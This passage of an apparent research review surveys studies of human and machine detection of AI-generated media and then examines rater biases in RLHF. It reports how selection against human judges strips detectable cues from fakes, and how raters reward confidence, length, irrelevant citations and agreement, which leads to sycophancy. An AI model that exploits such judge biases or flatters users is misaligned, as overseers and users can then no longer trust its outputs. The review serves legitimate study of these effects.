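This count probably understates how well people detect synthetic media. Ramos calculated each estimate's uncertainty from the number of raters, regardless of how many items each rater judged, so a study with two raters can never count as clearly above chance. In one such study, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

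Accuracy in large online quizzes is slightly higher than the pooled averages. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025), more than 12,500 players made about 287,000 judgments and were right 62% of the time. They did best on portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), which used only the most realistic of several Midjourney attempts at each picture, accuracy was 54%.

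Which medium is easier to judge also varies between studies. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested the same 172 people on both faces and voices. They classified 65% of faces correctly but only 54% of voices, the opposite of what one would expect from Ramos's review. The synthetic voices were clones of particular speakers, which earlier research had found harder to spot than generic synthetic speech. People who did well on faces were hardly more likely to do well on voices, so there may be no general ability to detect fakes.

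### Why some studies find much better detection

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that 1,664 adults judged portraits as real or AI-generated and were right 85% of the time. Half scored 90% or more. The fakes came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, both newer than the GANs that had fooled people years earlier.

Two other studies help to explain this, because all three took their real faces from the same public collection of Flickr photographs. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used fakes from StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on that collection, and people classified 49% of the images correctly. Ivory and colleagues used fakes from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise, and people classified 65% correctly. The real photographs therefore cannot explain why accuracy ranged from 49%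 to 85% across the three studies.

The fakes probably explain a good part of it. StyleGAN2 had been trained to imitate the same photographs that its images appeared beside, while ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 can make almost any kind of picture, and their images seem to have had a recognisable look. Many of Kim and Kim's participants said they relied on texture or a painting-like appearance, and those on phones who named texture scored about four points higher than otherwise similar people. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also selected against cues by removing fakes with visible faults, such as warping, before anyone judged them, although they did not test the discarded images for comparison.

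The judges and conditions also differed. Kim and Kim's participants did four practice trials with feedback, then judged only 20 portraits and received a score at the end. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' participants were mostly students earning course credit, who rated 200 faces in a session of about 100 minutes. Among Kim and Kim's volunteers, accuracy fell with each year of age, by 0.6 points on phones and 0.2 points on computers. A later paper on the same data puts average accuracy at about 88% for people in their twenties and 66% for people in their sixties.

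People may also be learning what AI images look like as they see more of them. Kim and Kim found that people who reported more exposure to AI content did better, but age could explain this correlation, since younger people both see more AI content and score higher. Training can raise accuracy, at least for some kinds of fakes.

How well people detect synthetic images depends on which generator made them, so an average across generators can hide large differences. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. They had six generators recreate each photograph and used the outputs without picking the best. The 136 participants flagged 93% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus and 83% from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but only 49% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

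Extra viewing time does not reliably help. In Tan and colleagues' study, the fastest fifth of answers were right 72% of the time and the slowest fifth 61%. Nichols and colleagues also found that accuracy fell close to guessing once people took more than eight or nine seconds. This is probably because people answer quickly when they notice something and hesitate when they don't, so slower answers go with harder images. Pavão, however, found that slower answers were more often right.

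### Sensitivity and the leaning towards "real"

Many of these studies report that people classify real items more accurately than fakes. Stockner and colleagues confirm this for faces across their whole sample. The difference may only reflect a tendency to answer "real", as with the lenient judge described earlier.

The usual measure of that leaning is the criterion, c:

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

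The value of c is zero for a judge who makes both kinds of error equally often and positive for one who leans towards accepting. The d' and c values in the next table are calculated from each study's overall rates, so they can differ slightly from averages of individual scores. The rates for Kim and Kim's study come from a later paper on the same data, *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

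| Study | Material | Fakes flagged | Real flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | faces, StyleGAN2 | 31% | 33% | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Pavão | people, Midjourney | 52% | 44% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ivory and colleagues | voices, clones | 51% | 44% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | video, mostly face swaps | 50% | 25% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Tan and colleagues | objects, six generators | 65% | 36% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
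| Ivory and colleagues | faces, Firefly | 57% | 26% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Kim and Kim | faces, two generators | 85% | 14% | 2.1 | 0.0 |

The bias towards answering "real" is common but not universal, and it is strongest for the StyleGAN2 faces, where people had the least evidence to judge from. People labelled 31% of these faces as fake, but they also labelled 33% of the real faces as fake, so the low detection rate mostly reflects how seldom they answered "fake".

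*As good as chance* reports that people have a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake and describes this as worse than chance. But a detection rate below 50% is worse than guessing only if people flag real items as fake more often than they flag deepfakes.

Tan and colleagues make the opposite mistake. They call the 49% detection rate for Gemini-3-Pro-Image indistinguishable from chance because it is close to 50%. But their participants flagged only 36% of real photographs, and if they had been guessing, they would have flagged fakes at the same rate. The 13-point difference gives a d' of about 0.3 and, with roughly 200 judgments per generator, is unlikely to be luck. So people could still tell fakes from real photographs somewhat better than chance, even with the hardest generator in the study.

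Their results for receipts and for photographs of damaged electronics differed mainly because participants were far more suspicious of receipts. Participants wrongly flagged 51% of real receipts but only 31% of real electronics photographs. They also caught more of the fakes among receipts, 71% compared with 57% for electronics. Sensitivity was similar, with d' at about 0.5 for receipts and 0.7 for electronics. People who rejected real receipts often cited creases, warping or crooked text as signs of a fake, though these are normal on thermal paper.

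Listeners can rely on the wrong cues as well. In Ivory and colleagues' study, people who said they paid attention to inflection were more likely to call voices real, but no more likely to be right. Those who said they paid attention to breathing were more accurate. These are self-reports, and the effects were small.

Ivory and colleagues point to truth-default theory, which holds that people assume something is authentic until they have a reason to doubt it. Participants in detection experiments already have such a reason, so the leaning towards "real" is probably stronger in ordinary life. One small experiment in Ramos's review, with 21 women, tested the effect of suspicion in conversations. Those who knew that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know.

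### When people fail and machines do not

Whether a fake is detectable depends on the judge as well as the fake. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues had 2,203 people and two algorithms classify the same sort of StyleGAN2 faces. People rated each face from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). The researchers measured sensitivity with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen real face gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and people averaged 0.53.

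The first algorithm, a neural network trained to find traces of generated images, classified 97% of the faces correctly, with equal accuracy on real and fake ones. The second looked for unusual patterns in the images' spatial frequencies, meaning how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel, and was right 79% of the time. The fakes still contained plenty of evidence of their origin after losing the cues people use. The network could therefore have served as a held-out check on human judges who thought the problem was gone.

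Not everyone was guessing. Individual scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.92. With 100 real and 100 fake faces, most guessers would score between 0.42 and 0.58, so the person who scored 0.92 had certainly noticed some difference between the real and fake faces. The person who scored 0.31 either read some cue backwards or misread the scale.

The result reversed for video. Another 1,901 people watched 70 ten-second clips and reached an average AUC of 0.67, with 63% of clips classified correctly. The better of two algorithms classified 49% correctly and the other 39%. The better one flagged 83% of the fakes, but also 86% of the real clips. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues plausibly suggest that movement gives people useful cues. However, the study cannot show that machines are worse at video in general, because the researchers deliberately chose algorithms that had not trained on this collection of clips.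 The test therefore partly measured how well old detectors handle unfamiliar material.

Citing earlier research, Kim and colleagues note that specialised detectors are very accurate on the generators they were trained on, but less accurate on new generators and on files that have been processed after generation. For example, Tan and colleagues ran three specialised detectors on their 1,200 fakes. The detectors caught 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of them, while people caught 65%. The detector that caught 1.2% may be the same network that scored 97% on StyleGAN2 faces, since both papers credit theirs to a group led by Wang.

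These figures depend both on how well the detectors distinguish fakes from real images and on how readily they call any image fake, though. Tan and colleagues counted an image as flagged only if the detector gave it a probability above 0.5 of being synthetic. All three detectors called nearly every real image real, so they may have given fakes somewhat higher probabilities than real images, but still below 0.5. The low rates show that the detectors were useless as supplied, but they don't rule out traces in the images that a retrained detector could find.

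General-purpose AI models showed this gap between ranking and flagging. Tan and colleagues gave the same images to four models that can read pictures, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of them called a real photograph fake, but they missed more than half of the fakes and caught only 6% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The models' stated confidence contained evidence that their verdicts left out. When the researchers used both to rank the images by how likely they were to be fake, three of the four models separated real from fake better than people did. Gemini 3 Flash ranked a fake above a real image 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people.

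Models released a few months later did much better, although on a different set of images. Kim and colleagues tested 19 models on the portraits from Kim and Kim's study and gave each one four labelled examples, as the human participants had received. None of the 14 models they tested in June 2026 beat adults in their twenties, who averaged 88.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 flagged all 132 AI portraits, but also 23% of the real ones. Its d' was 3.4, compared with about 2.4 for young adults, but its overall score was no better than theirs because it answered "AI" too often.

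The models' answers were also less consistent than these scores suggest. When Kim and colleagues changed the four examples, models changed their answers at least once over six passes on about a quarter of the images, though some of this was ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% across five sets of examples but scored only 84.5% with one of them.

People and models make different mistakes, which is a reason to use both. On Tan and colleagues' images, the four models tended to fail together, and all four missed the same 39% of the fakes. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 10%. People's errors overlapped much less with the models'. One realistically rendered fake showed burnt toast served with fresh diced tomatoes. All four models accepted it as real with high confidence, and one model's output cited natural-looking textures and lighting.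 A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes.

Most people were right and most models were wrong on 19% of the images, and the reverse was true on 10%. Most people and most models were both wrong on another 15%. Tan and colleagues conclude that no method that looks only at the image can authenticate that 15%. Their data do not support this conclusion, since a better model or a more skilled person might still judge those images correctly.

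### When fakes pass more often than the real thing

In 2023, Miller and colleagues reported that people judged GAN-generated White faces to be human more often than photographs of actual White people. They called this effect AI hyperrealism.

The finding has had mixed support. In Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study, people accepted 69% of StyleGAN2 faces as real and 67% of real ones. The researchers describe this as hyperrealism, but the two-point difference is very small, and the AUC from the same ratings showed detection slightly better than chance. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people accepted 62% of 64-pixel StyleGAN faces and 61% of real ones. Both results look more like a lack of usable cues than like cues that misled people.

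Ivory and colleagues looked for the effect with faces from Firefly and found the opposite. People judged 74% of real faces and 43% of synthetic faces to be real. The switch from GANs to diffusion models may explain the difference, but so may two other changes. The faces were balanced across four ethnic groups, whereas the original effect was clearest for White faces, and participants saw labelled examples of real and synthetic faces before they began. Kim and Kim's participants, who also judged newer kinds of fake, did not show the effect either.

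It is also unclear why some GAN faces seemed so real. One proposal is that they are unusually average and people take average-looking faces to be real. Ivory and colleagues found no hyperrealism in their study, which would fit this proposal, since people rated the synthetic faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones. But Ivory and colleagues also cite recent work in which averageness did not reliably predict how real a face looked.

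In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) asked ordinary readers to tell poems by famous poets from imitations by ChatGPT. The readers were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. With equal numbers of both kinds, they judged human poems to be AI-generated about seven percentage points more often than they did the AI poems.

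Readers who know more about poetry may not make this mistake. The only poetry study in Ramos's review used two expert critics, and both correctly identified the AI poem. Two judges are too few to establish much, but their result suggests that reversal depends on the judge as well as the material.

In another apparent case from the review, twenty university instructors who assessed translations from English into Arabic had only a 28% chance of correctly identifying a machine translation. This might be reversal, or the instructors might have called most translations human. The review doesn't say how often they flagged human translations as machine translations, which we would need to know to tell which explanation is right.

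### Better imitation without selection by people

People struggle to detect many recent fakes, but this does not show that human selection has removed the cues, because generators can improve for other reasons. Tan and colleagues make a similar claim, that developers have tuned the best generators to remove the features people use to spot fakes, but they do not test it.

Zhou and colleagues tested StyleGAN at three points in its training. Evaluators were wrong about 29.5% of images at the first point, 45.9% at the second and 50.3% at the last. Human judges played no part in this improvement, because the generator was learning to get past a second network that compared its images with real photographs. A system that copies its source closely enough loses the cues people use to detect it, whether or not people judge its outputs during training.

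Newer generators are not always harder to detect. People were far better at detecting portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 than faces from StyleGAN2, which is years older. Generators also differ in design, training data and purpose, so comparing two of them does not isolate any effect of human selection.

Tan and colleagues did not pick the most convincing images, so selection of finished outputs cannot explain why people missed so many fakes from the harder generators. The generators' developers may have trained them on human preferences, which would be selection at an earlier stage, but detection rates cannot show whether they did. To measure the effect of selection, an experiment has to keep the generator fixed and change only how its outputs are chosen.

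## Experiments in which fakes were chosen for passing

Several experiments have measured how selection affects fakes by varying how people, or programs that predict people's verdicts, choose among a generator's outputs. They used poems, pictures, online profiles and artificial moths. In all of them, a fake could not become genuine, so correction was impossible, as with the unanswerable questions discussed earlier. Any gain in passing had to come from cue loss or from features that people wrongly take for signs of truth. The experiments can show how strong these effects are, but not how often training would produce them in a system that could also pass by being right.

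Whether throwing out pictures with malformed hands counts as correction depends on what the judge wants to know. It leaves better illustrations for someone who needs normal hands, but it removes a cue for someone trying to tell whether a picture is a photograph.

### Poems picked by people and poems drawn at random

*Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) reports the cleanest of these tests, which was part of two studies with 830 people in total. The poems came from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

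In the first study, amateurs wrote short poems from two given opening lines, and GPT-2 continued the same two lines. The researchers chose which of GPT-2's poems to use. Readers saw ten pairs, each with one human poem and one machine poem, and could earn €0.50 for telling which was which. They were right 50.2% of the time. This study had no unselected poems, so it could not show whether the selection mattered.

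In the second study, the human poems were by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and the full-size GPT-2 produced a set of continuations from the opening lines of each. Some readers saw the poem that the two researchers agreed was the best in the set, while others saw one drawn at random from the same set. The d' values here are calculated from the average scores, and the preferences come from a separate group of readers.

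| GPT-2's poems | Pairs judged correctly, of 10 | d' | Pairs in which readers preferred the human poem, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by the researchers | 5.37 | 0.1 | 6.23 |
| Drawn at random | 6.55 | 0.6 | 6.69 |

The model and the opening lines were the same in both conditions, so the selection explains the gap in accuracy. The evidence that readers of the picked poems were only guessing is weaker. They scored slightly above five, and a Bayesian analysis favoured guessing by less than two to one. The study also used only ten pairs of poems and one pair of selectors. Still, it shows that selectors can make detection harder without trying to fool anyone, since Köbis and Mossink picked the poems they thought best.

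### Pictures picked from thousands

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues studied selection among pictures of people on a much larger scale in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025). They collected 149 real photographs and used Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion to make more than 3,000 images of similar scenes. From these they kept 450 that did not look generated at first glance. Visitors to a public website judged one image at a time and learned the right answer after each. In total, 50,444 people made 749,828 judgments, including those on a later set of uncurated images.

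Visitors still correctly identified 76% of the curated fakes, along with 74% of real photographs, for a d' of about 1.3 with almost no bias toward calling images real or fake. These averages leave out 68 fakes and four photographs that more than 90% of visitors got right, so accuracy on the full set was higher. Detection rates for individual fakes ranged from 32% to 99%. Visitors varied too, and 34% of those who judged at least ten images got nine or more of their first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing.

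To measure the effect of their own curation, Kamali and colleagues reran the prompts for 39 of the curated fakes at least 11 times each and put all 482 new images on the site. The curated images were harder to detect than 84% of the new ones. Of the 39 curated images, 35 were harder to detect than the average of their new versions, and 18 were harder than all of them. If curation had made no difference, we would expect only about three to be harder than all of their new versions.

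The gain from curation appears to depend heavily on how well the curated image passed.

| Detection rate of the curated image | Average extra detection for new images from the same prompt |
|---|---|
| 30–50% | 31 points |
| 50–60% | 23 points |
| 60–70% | 11 points |
| 70–80% | 8 points |
| Above 80% | 4 points |

Part of this pattern comes from how Kamali and colleagues chose the 39 images. They selected them by band of measured detection rate, so the 30–50% band contains images that had turned out unusually hard to detect. Another image generated from the same prompt will usually be easier to detect, so a gap will appear even if nobody curated anything. Measurement error would have the same effect, but it should be small here, since each image in the main set received about 900 judgments on average. The steep slope in the table is therefore poor evidence that curation works best on the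 most convincing images.

The same reasoning applies to the bottom row. Images that people detected more than 80% of the time were there because they had turned out easy, so new versions should have been harder to detect. They were four points easier instead, which suggests that choosing the images had a real effect. However, visitors judged the curated images between February and June 2024 and the new ones between June and August. If the later visitors were more skilled, or more inclined to answer "AI", that would also have widened the gap.

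The prompt, as well as the choosing, affected how hard a fake was to detect. When a curated image was hard to detect, new versions made from the same prompt tended to be too, with a correlation of 0.53. A prompt for a portrait of a blond American faculty member repeatedly gave convincing results, while one for an astronaut's family photo with two toddlers rarely did. Portraits have blurred backgrounds and simple poses, so there is less in them to get wrong. The hardest tenth of fakes to detect included 16% of the portraits and 3% of the posed groups.

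Selection can therefore change what a set of outputs shows as well as its quality. Kamali and colleagues had so much trouble getting acceptable group pictures from Stable Diffusion that 75% of the images they used from it were portraits, compared with 30% for Midjourney and Firefly. A judge who saw only the finished set would see fewer mistakes and might not notice that the difficult scenes were missing.

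Kamali and colleagues concluded that the need for human curation was a bottleneck to producing convincing fakes in bulk. In Kellogg Insight's *When Put to the Test, Are We Any Good at Spotting AI* (2025), Matthew Groh, who led the research, said he did not expect a deluge of photorealistic images that year. The conclusion about curation holds for the generators of 2024, but Tan and colleagues' uncurated fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image fooled people about half the time.

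### Which flaws survived

Kamali and colleagues also recorded the flaws that remained in the more convincing images. Four of them independently labelled the flaws in the 218 fakes that people detected less than 80% of the time, and others checked the labels. Visitors also left 34,675 comments on why they thought an image was generated, which the researchers sorted by theme using GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model.

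| Type of flaw | Example | Share of the 218 harder fakes | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | slack guitar strings | 58.7% | 21% |
| Anatomical | extra fingers | 51.4% | 61% |
| Stylistic | waxy skin | 39.0% | 30% |
| Physical | shadows falling in different directions | 9.2% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | a soldier in the wrong uniform | 5.5% | 4% |

Functional flaws were the most common in the harder fakes, yet visitors mentioned anatomy about three times as often as functional flaws. We would expect this pattern from selective cue loss, because people who choose images check the hands and faces and discard those with obvious faults, but let through a tennis racket with a lopsided frame. Fakes with functional flaws were also more likely to come close to fooling people. About 33% had detection rates between 40% and 60%, compared with 21% of those with anatomical flaws and 22%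 of those with stylistic ones.

Other explanations fit the same figures. The labels cover only the harder fakes, but visitors could comment on any image, so many of their comments about anatomy may have been about grotesque hands that everybody spotted. The generators may also have made more functional errors to begin with. Testing whether selection changed the mix of errors would require labeling the 2,500 or so discarded images in the same way and comparing the two sets. Half of the harder fakes still had anatomical flaws, so selection clearly had not eliminated the cue that people know best, though the remaining flaws may have been subtler.

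The viewing times give some further support. After a visitor's first five images, the site assigned each new image a random time limit.

| Viewing time | Fakes detected | Fakes on which people did no better than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |

Accuracy on real photographs also rose, from 72% at one second to 77% at five, and then levelled off, so visitors were getting better at telling real images from fake ones, not just becoming more suspicious. People in the earlier studies chose how long to look, but here the time limits were random, so these results show that looking longer helps, at least with these images. For one Stable Diffusion picture of a group, detection rose from 27% at one second to 70% at twenty.

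Accuracy improved most with unlimited time on images with functional flaws, by 18%, compared with 11% for anatomical and stylistic flaws. Kamali and colleagues had kept images that passed at first glance, so the remaining flaws would be expected to take longer to find. Selecting fakes that pass a quick look may leave cues that people can find with more time. Showing that the selection caused this pattern would require testing people on the uncurated images under the same time limits.

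### Profiles chosen by a model of the reader

People chose the poems and pictures themselves, but in RLHF a reward model trained on people's verdicts does most of the choosing. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) tested a small version of this in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-3 on real profiles from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelancing site Guru, then asked people which profiles a machine had written.

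In the three main experiments, readers were right 50% to 52% of the time. Neither a bonus for high scores nor telling readers the answer after each profile helped. Readers agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce, so they were not guessing at random. To explain this agreement, Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made readers call a profile AI-written with those that actually made it more likely to be AI-written.

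| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers called it AI-written | Odds that it was |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | up 8% | up 47% |
| Nonsensical | up 11% | up 23% |
| Grammatical problems | up 5% | down 15% |
| Long words | up 3% | down 22% |
| Rare word pairs | up 4% | down 33% |
| Contractions | down 5% | up 13% |
| Family words | down 9% | no clear difference |
| First-person pronouns | down 8% | no clear difference |

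Repetition and nonsense were real signs of a machine-written profile, but readers gave them too little weight. A simple rule based only on those two cues, as labeled by a separate group of people, was right 58.8% of the time. Readers' reliance on mistaken cues cancelled out this advantage. Those who took bad grammar as a sign of a machine suspected the wrong profiles, because people made more grammatical mistakes than the models did.

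Jakesch and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict readers' verdicts. One type used a list of text features, and another was a small GPT-2 that learned directly from the verdicts. Both were right only about 58% of the time on new profiles. The researchers generated many profiles and kept the 20% that a classifier rated most likely to pass as human. In each setting, they showed a random 100 of these to new readers.

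| Profiles | Judged human |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 51.7% |
| AI-written, unselected | 51.6% |
| AI-written, selected | 65.7% |

Before selection, readers could not tell the two kinds apart, and d' was zero. After selection it was about −0.4, a clear case of reversal, and the 14-point gap is much larger than the two-point difference for StyleGAN2 faces. On the freelancing profiles, where the researchers combined both types of classifier, readers judged 71% of the selected fakes to be human. (Answers of "not sure" counted as not human, which lowers all of these percentages.)

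The selection was mild. A single round kept a fifth of the outputs, which moves the distribution by log 5, or 1.6 nats. The classifiers also predicted individual verdicts poorly, because readers agreed so little. But averaging over many readers cancels their individual disagreements and leaves any small bias they share, so even a weak model of the judge can change the overall pass rate considerably.

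The selected texts were not necessarily better profiles. One example for the freelancing site opens with "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two" and then says that its author has mastered nothing in particular. Mentions of family made readers think a person had written the text, but such details do little to recommend a freelancer.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from adding mistaken signs of humanity and how much from removing real signs of a machine. The classifiers learned from whatever cues readers relied on, valid or not. Removing a valid cue can even make fakes seem more human than real items, because real items sometimes have it too. In the separate labelling task, people called 13.6% of AI-written profiles nonsensical, but also 9.6% of human ones, so a batch of fakes with no nonsense would look more human than the real profiles on that feature.

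### A hundred generations of moths

Each of these experiments used only one round of selection. The best evidence on the effect of many rounds comes from camouflage research, where each generation of prey descends from the prey that predators missed.

Bond and Kamil (2002), in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, had four blue jays hunt digital moths on a computer screen. The moths were small grey triangles on a speckled background, and half of the screens had no moth at all. A jay got a food pellet for pecking a moth, and if it found none, it pecked a green circle to move on. Each moth's wing pattern came from a string of 117 bytes that worked like a chromosome. After each day's hunting, a program combined the strings of two parents to make each new moth and added random mutations. A moth that the jays had overlooked was 2.5 times as likely to become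 a parent as the average moth they had found.

Bond and Kamil ran this experiment for 100 generations of 200 moths, three times from the same starting population. They also simulated two controls, with 200 lines of each. In one, moths bred at random. In the other, better-hidden moths bred more, at rates based on the jays' average performance, but a moth gained nothing from looking unusual.

| | Start | Last five generations | Compared with random breeding | Compared with selection for concealment only |
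|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the background | 0.47 | 0.60 | higher in all three runs | lower |
| Variety of patterns | 0.27 | 0.53 | higher in two of three runs | higher in all three runs |

Concealment rose by 29% and variety by 95%. Concealment also rose a little under random breeding, the control, because the starting moths happened to be easier to see than the average moth the program could produce. Without that control, some of this drift would have looked like an effect of the jays.

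The jays' average accuracy nevertheless stayed almost constant over each run of 100 generations and rose from one run to the next. The moths had become harder to find, in that better-matched ones escaped more often. The jays found 92% of the least concealed moths and 76% of the most concealed. But the birds were learning while the moths evolved, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. The detection rate can therefore stay steady despite considerable cue loss if the judge is improving at the same time. A judge who stopped learning would presumably have fallen behind.

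Variety grew because of how the jays searched. A bird that has just found one kind of moth is better at finding others like it, an effect biologists call a search image. Among the best-concealed moths, those that looked unlike the last one found were much more likely to escape, so rare patterns had an advantage until they became common. People show the same effect. In an online game by Troscianko and colleagues, players searching for crabs against natural backgrounds did worse when the type of crab changed, especially if the crabs had markings that broke up their outline.

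Fakes that get past a judge who concentrates on common types are likely to do so in many different ways. Each new cue will therefore catch only some of them, whereas a single cue could catch them all if they passed in the same way.

### When human searchers select the prey

The breeding software *CamoEvo* uses people instead of jays. In the demonstration by Hancock and Troscianko, volunteers searched photographs of leaf litter, scrubland or spring vegetation for 24 triangular targets per generation, and had up to 15 seconds to click on each. The targets that took longest to find survived and bred. Over 15 generations, search times rose on all three backgrounds, although more slowly on vegetation. Practice should have made the volunteers faster, so the rise in search times is probably an underestimate of how much the targets improved.

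*Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns under selection* included a control that the demonstration lacked, in which the software chose the parents at random. Twelve volunteers each hunted one population for 16 generations, with four targets in every picture. Half of the populations started with colours close to those of the gravel background. These became steadily better camouflaged and harder to find, and matched the background's colour and brightness more closely than the randomly bred populations. The other half started with a much wider range of colours and showed no consistent difference from the randomly bred populations. The study attributes this to the volunteers learning faster than the conspicuous targets could improve.

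The trials with wild birds also used the wide colour range, which may explain why the camouflage there improved so little. In one of the better cases, the average colour difference between prey and gravel fell from 10.3 to 9.3 over 11 generations, when any difference above about 3 is easy to see. Selection against visible fakes seems to work best when some of them already nearly pass. If that holds for other kinds of fake, the same amount of selection will remove more cues from a good generator than from a bad one.

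In all of these experiments, only the fakes were under selection. The real photographs, human poems and gravel did not change. Sherratt and Beatty, in *The evolution of warning signals as reliable indicators of prey defence*, let both sides evolve. People foraged for two species of computer-generated prey, one worth catching and one whose defences made it unprofitable. The two species looked alike in their hidden forms but different in their conspicuous ones. The defended prey became conspicuous and the undefended prey stayed hidden, so appearance became a reliable sign of which prey were defended. Selection by human judges can therefore create a trustworthy cue as well as destroy one, provided that the honest side gains from being recognised and the other side cannot copy the signal.

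## What raters of AI answers look at, and how their task differs from spotting fakes

Readers of the poems and profiles had to decide who wrote them. A rater of AI answers already knows that a machine wrote them and has to decide which one is better. Checking an answer's accuracy takes work, and several features that are easy to see also affect raters' votes. Researchers have measured the effects of confidence, length, layout, citations and agreement with the person asking.

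### Confidence

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score 900 texts for overall quality and another group mark ten kinds of error in them. A refusal to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

The researchers then told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, hid this instruction from the crowdworkers, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' check found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Selecting ordinary answers over cautious ones in this study would have raised the error rate.

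Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between an answer's quality score and how assertive it seemed, but this doesn't show which caused the other. At the same rated quality, Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models. This only hints that RLHF makes models more assertive, because the models differed in many other ways.

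Accurately placed hedges can help people reject an AI's incorrect messages. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added hedges to an AI partner's messages. When they hedged exactly the incorrect messages, people's acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34%. When they placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct messages, and people did not become measurably better at telling correct messages from incorrect ones.

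### Length, layout and citations

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks models by these votes. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, published a correction for style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists to the formula that turns votes into scores. Length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

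Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction could remove some real quality along with the style, because longer answers may also be better. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar correction that also covers loading time. These corrections change how models rank, but a developer who trains on the uncorrected votes still rewards length.

More recent work finds the same kind of cue. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that bold text and a varied vocabulary were the most stable correlates of winning in a French government-backed arena. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), ratings rose by 5.6 points for each standard deviation of extra length, and adding what people had said they valued did not improve predictions of what they rewarded.

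Citations ought to be a better cue than length, since a reader can follow them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from the public on answers by models that search the web. *SciArena* (2025) covers 20,832 votes by 102 researchers, who compared answers to scientific questions after an hour of training. Both projects used a language model to check whether citations supported the claims they were cited for.

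| Feature | Public (Search Arena) | Researchers (SciArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Number of citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Citations that don't | 0.27 (irrelevant only) | −0.15 (irrelevant or contradicting) |

These are coefficients in the same kind of formula that RLHF uses to fit reward models. A coefficient of 0.29 means that an answer that scores one unit higher on that feature, and is otherwise equal, wins about 57% of the time. Members of the public rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while the researchers penalised the bad ones.

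Expertise may not explain the whole difference. *SciArena* also gave both models in each comparison the same retrieved papers and removed most formatting. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the researchers' votes, holding length, content and the variety of sources constant. Extra citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points per standard deviation, while more varied sources raised it by 1.8 points. The researchers could open the cited sources. Four language models that judged the same answers without that access favoured varied sources more strongly, by 5 to 8 points.

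### Agreement

A model is sycophantic if it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of this behaviour in human preference data. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, then fitted a model to predict which answer people chose. Any one feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, although people also tended to choose truthful answers.

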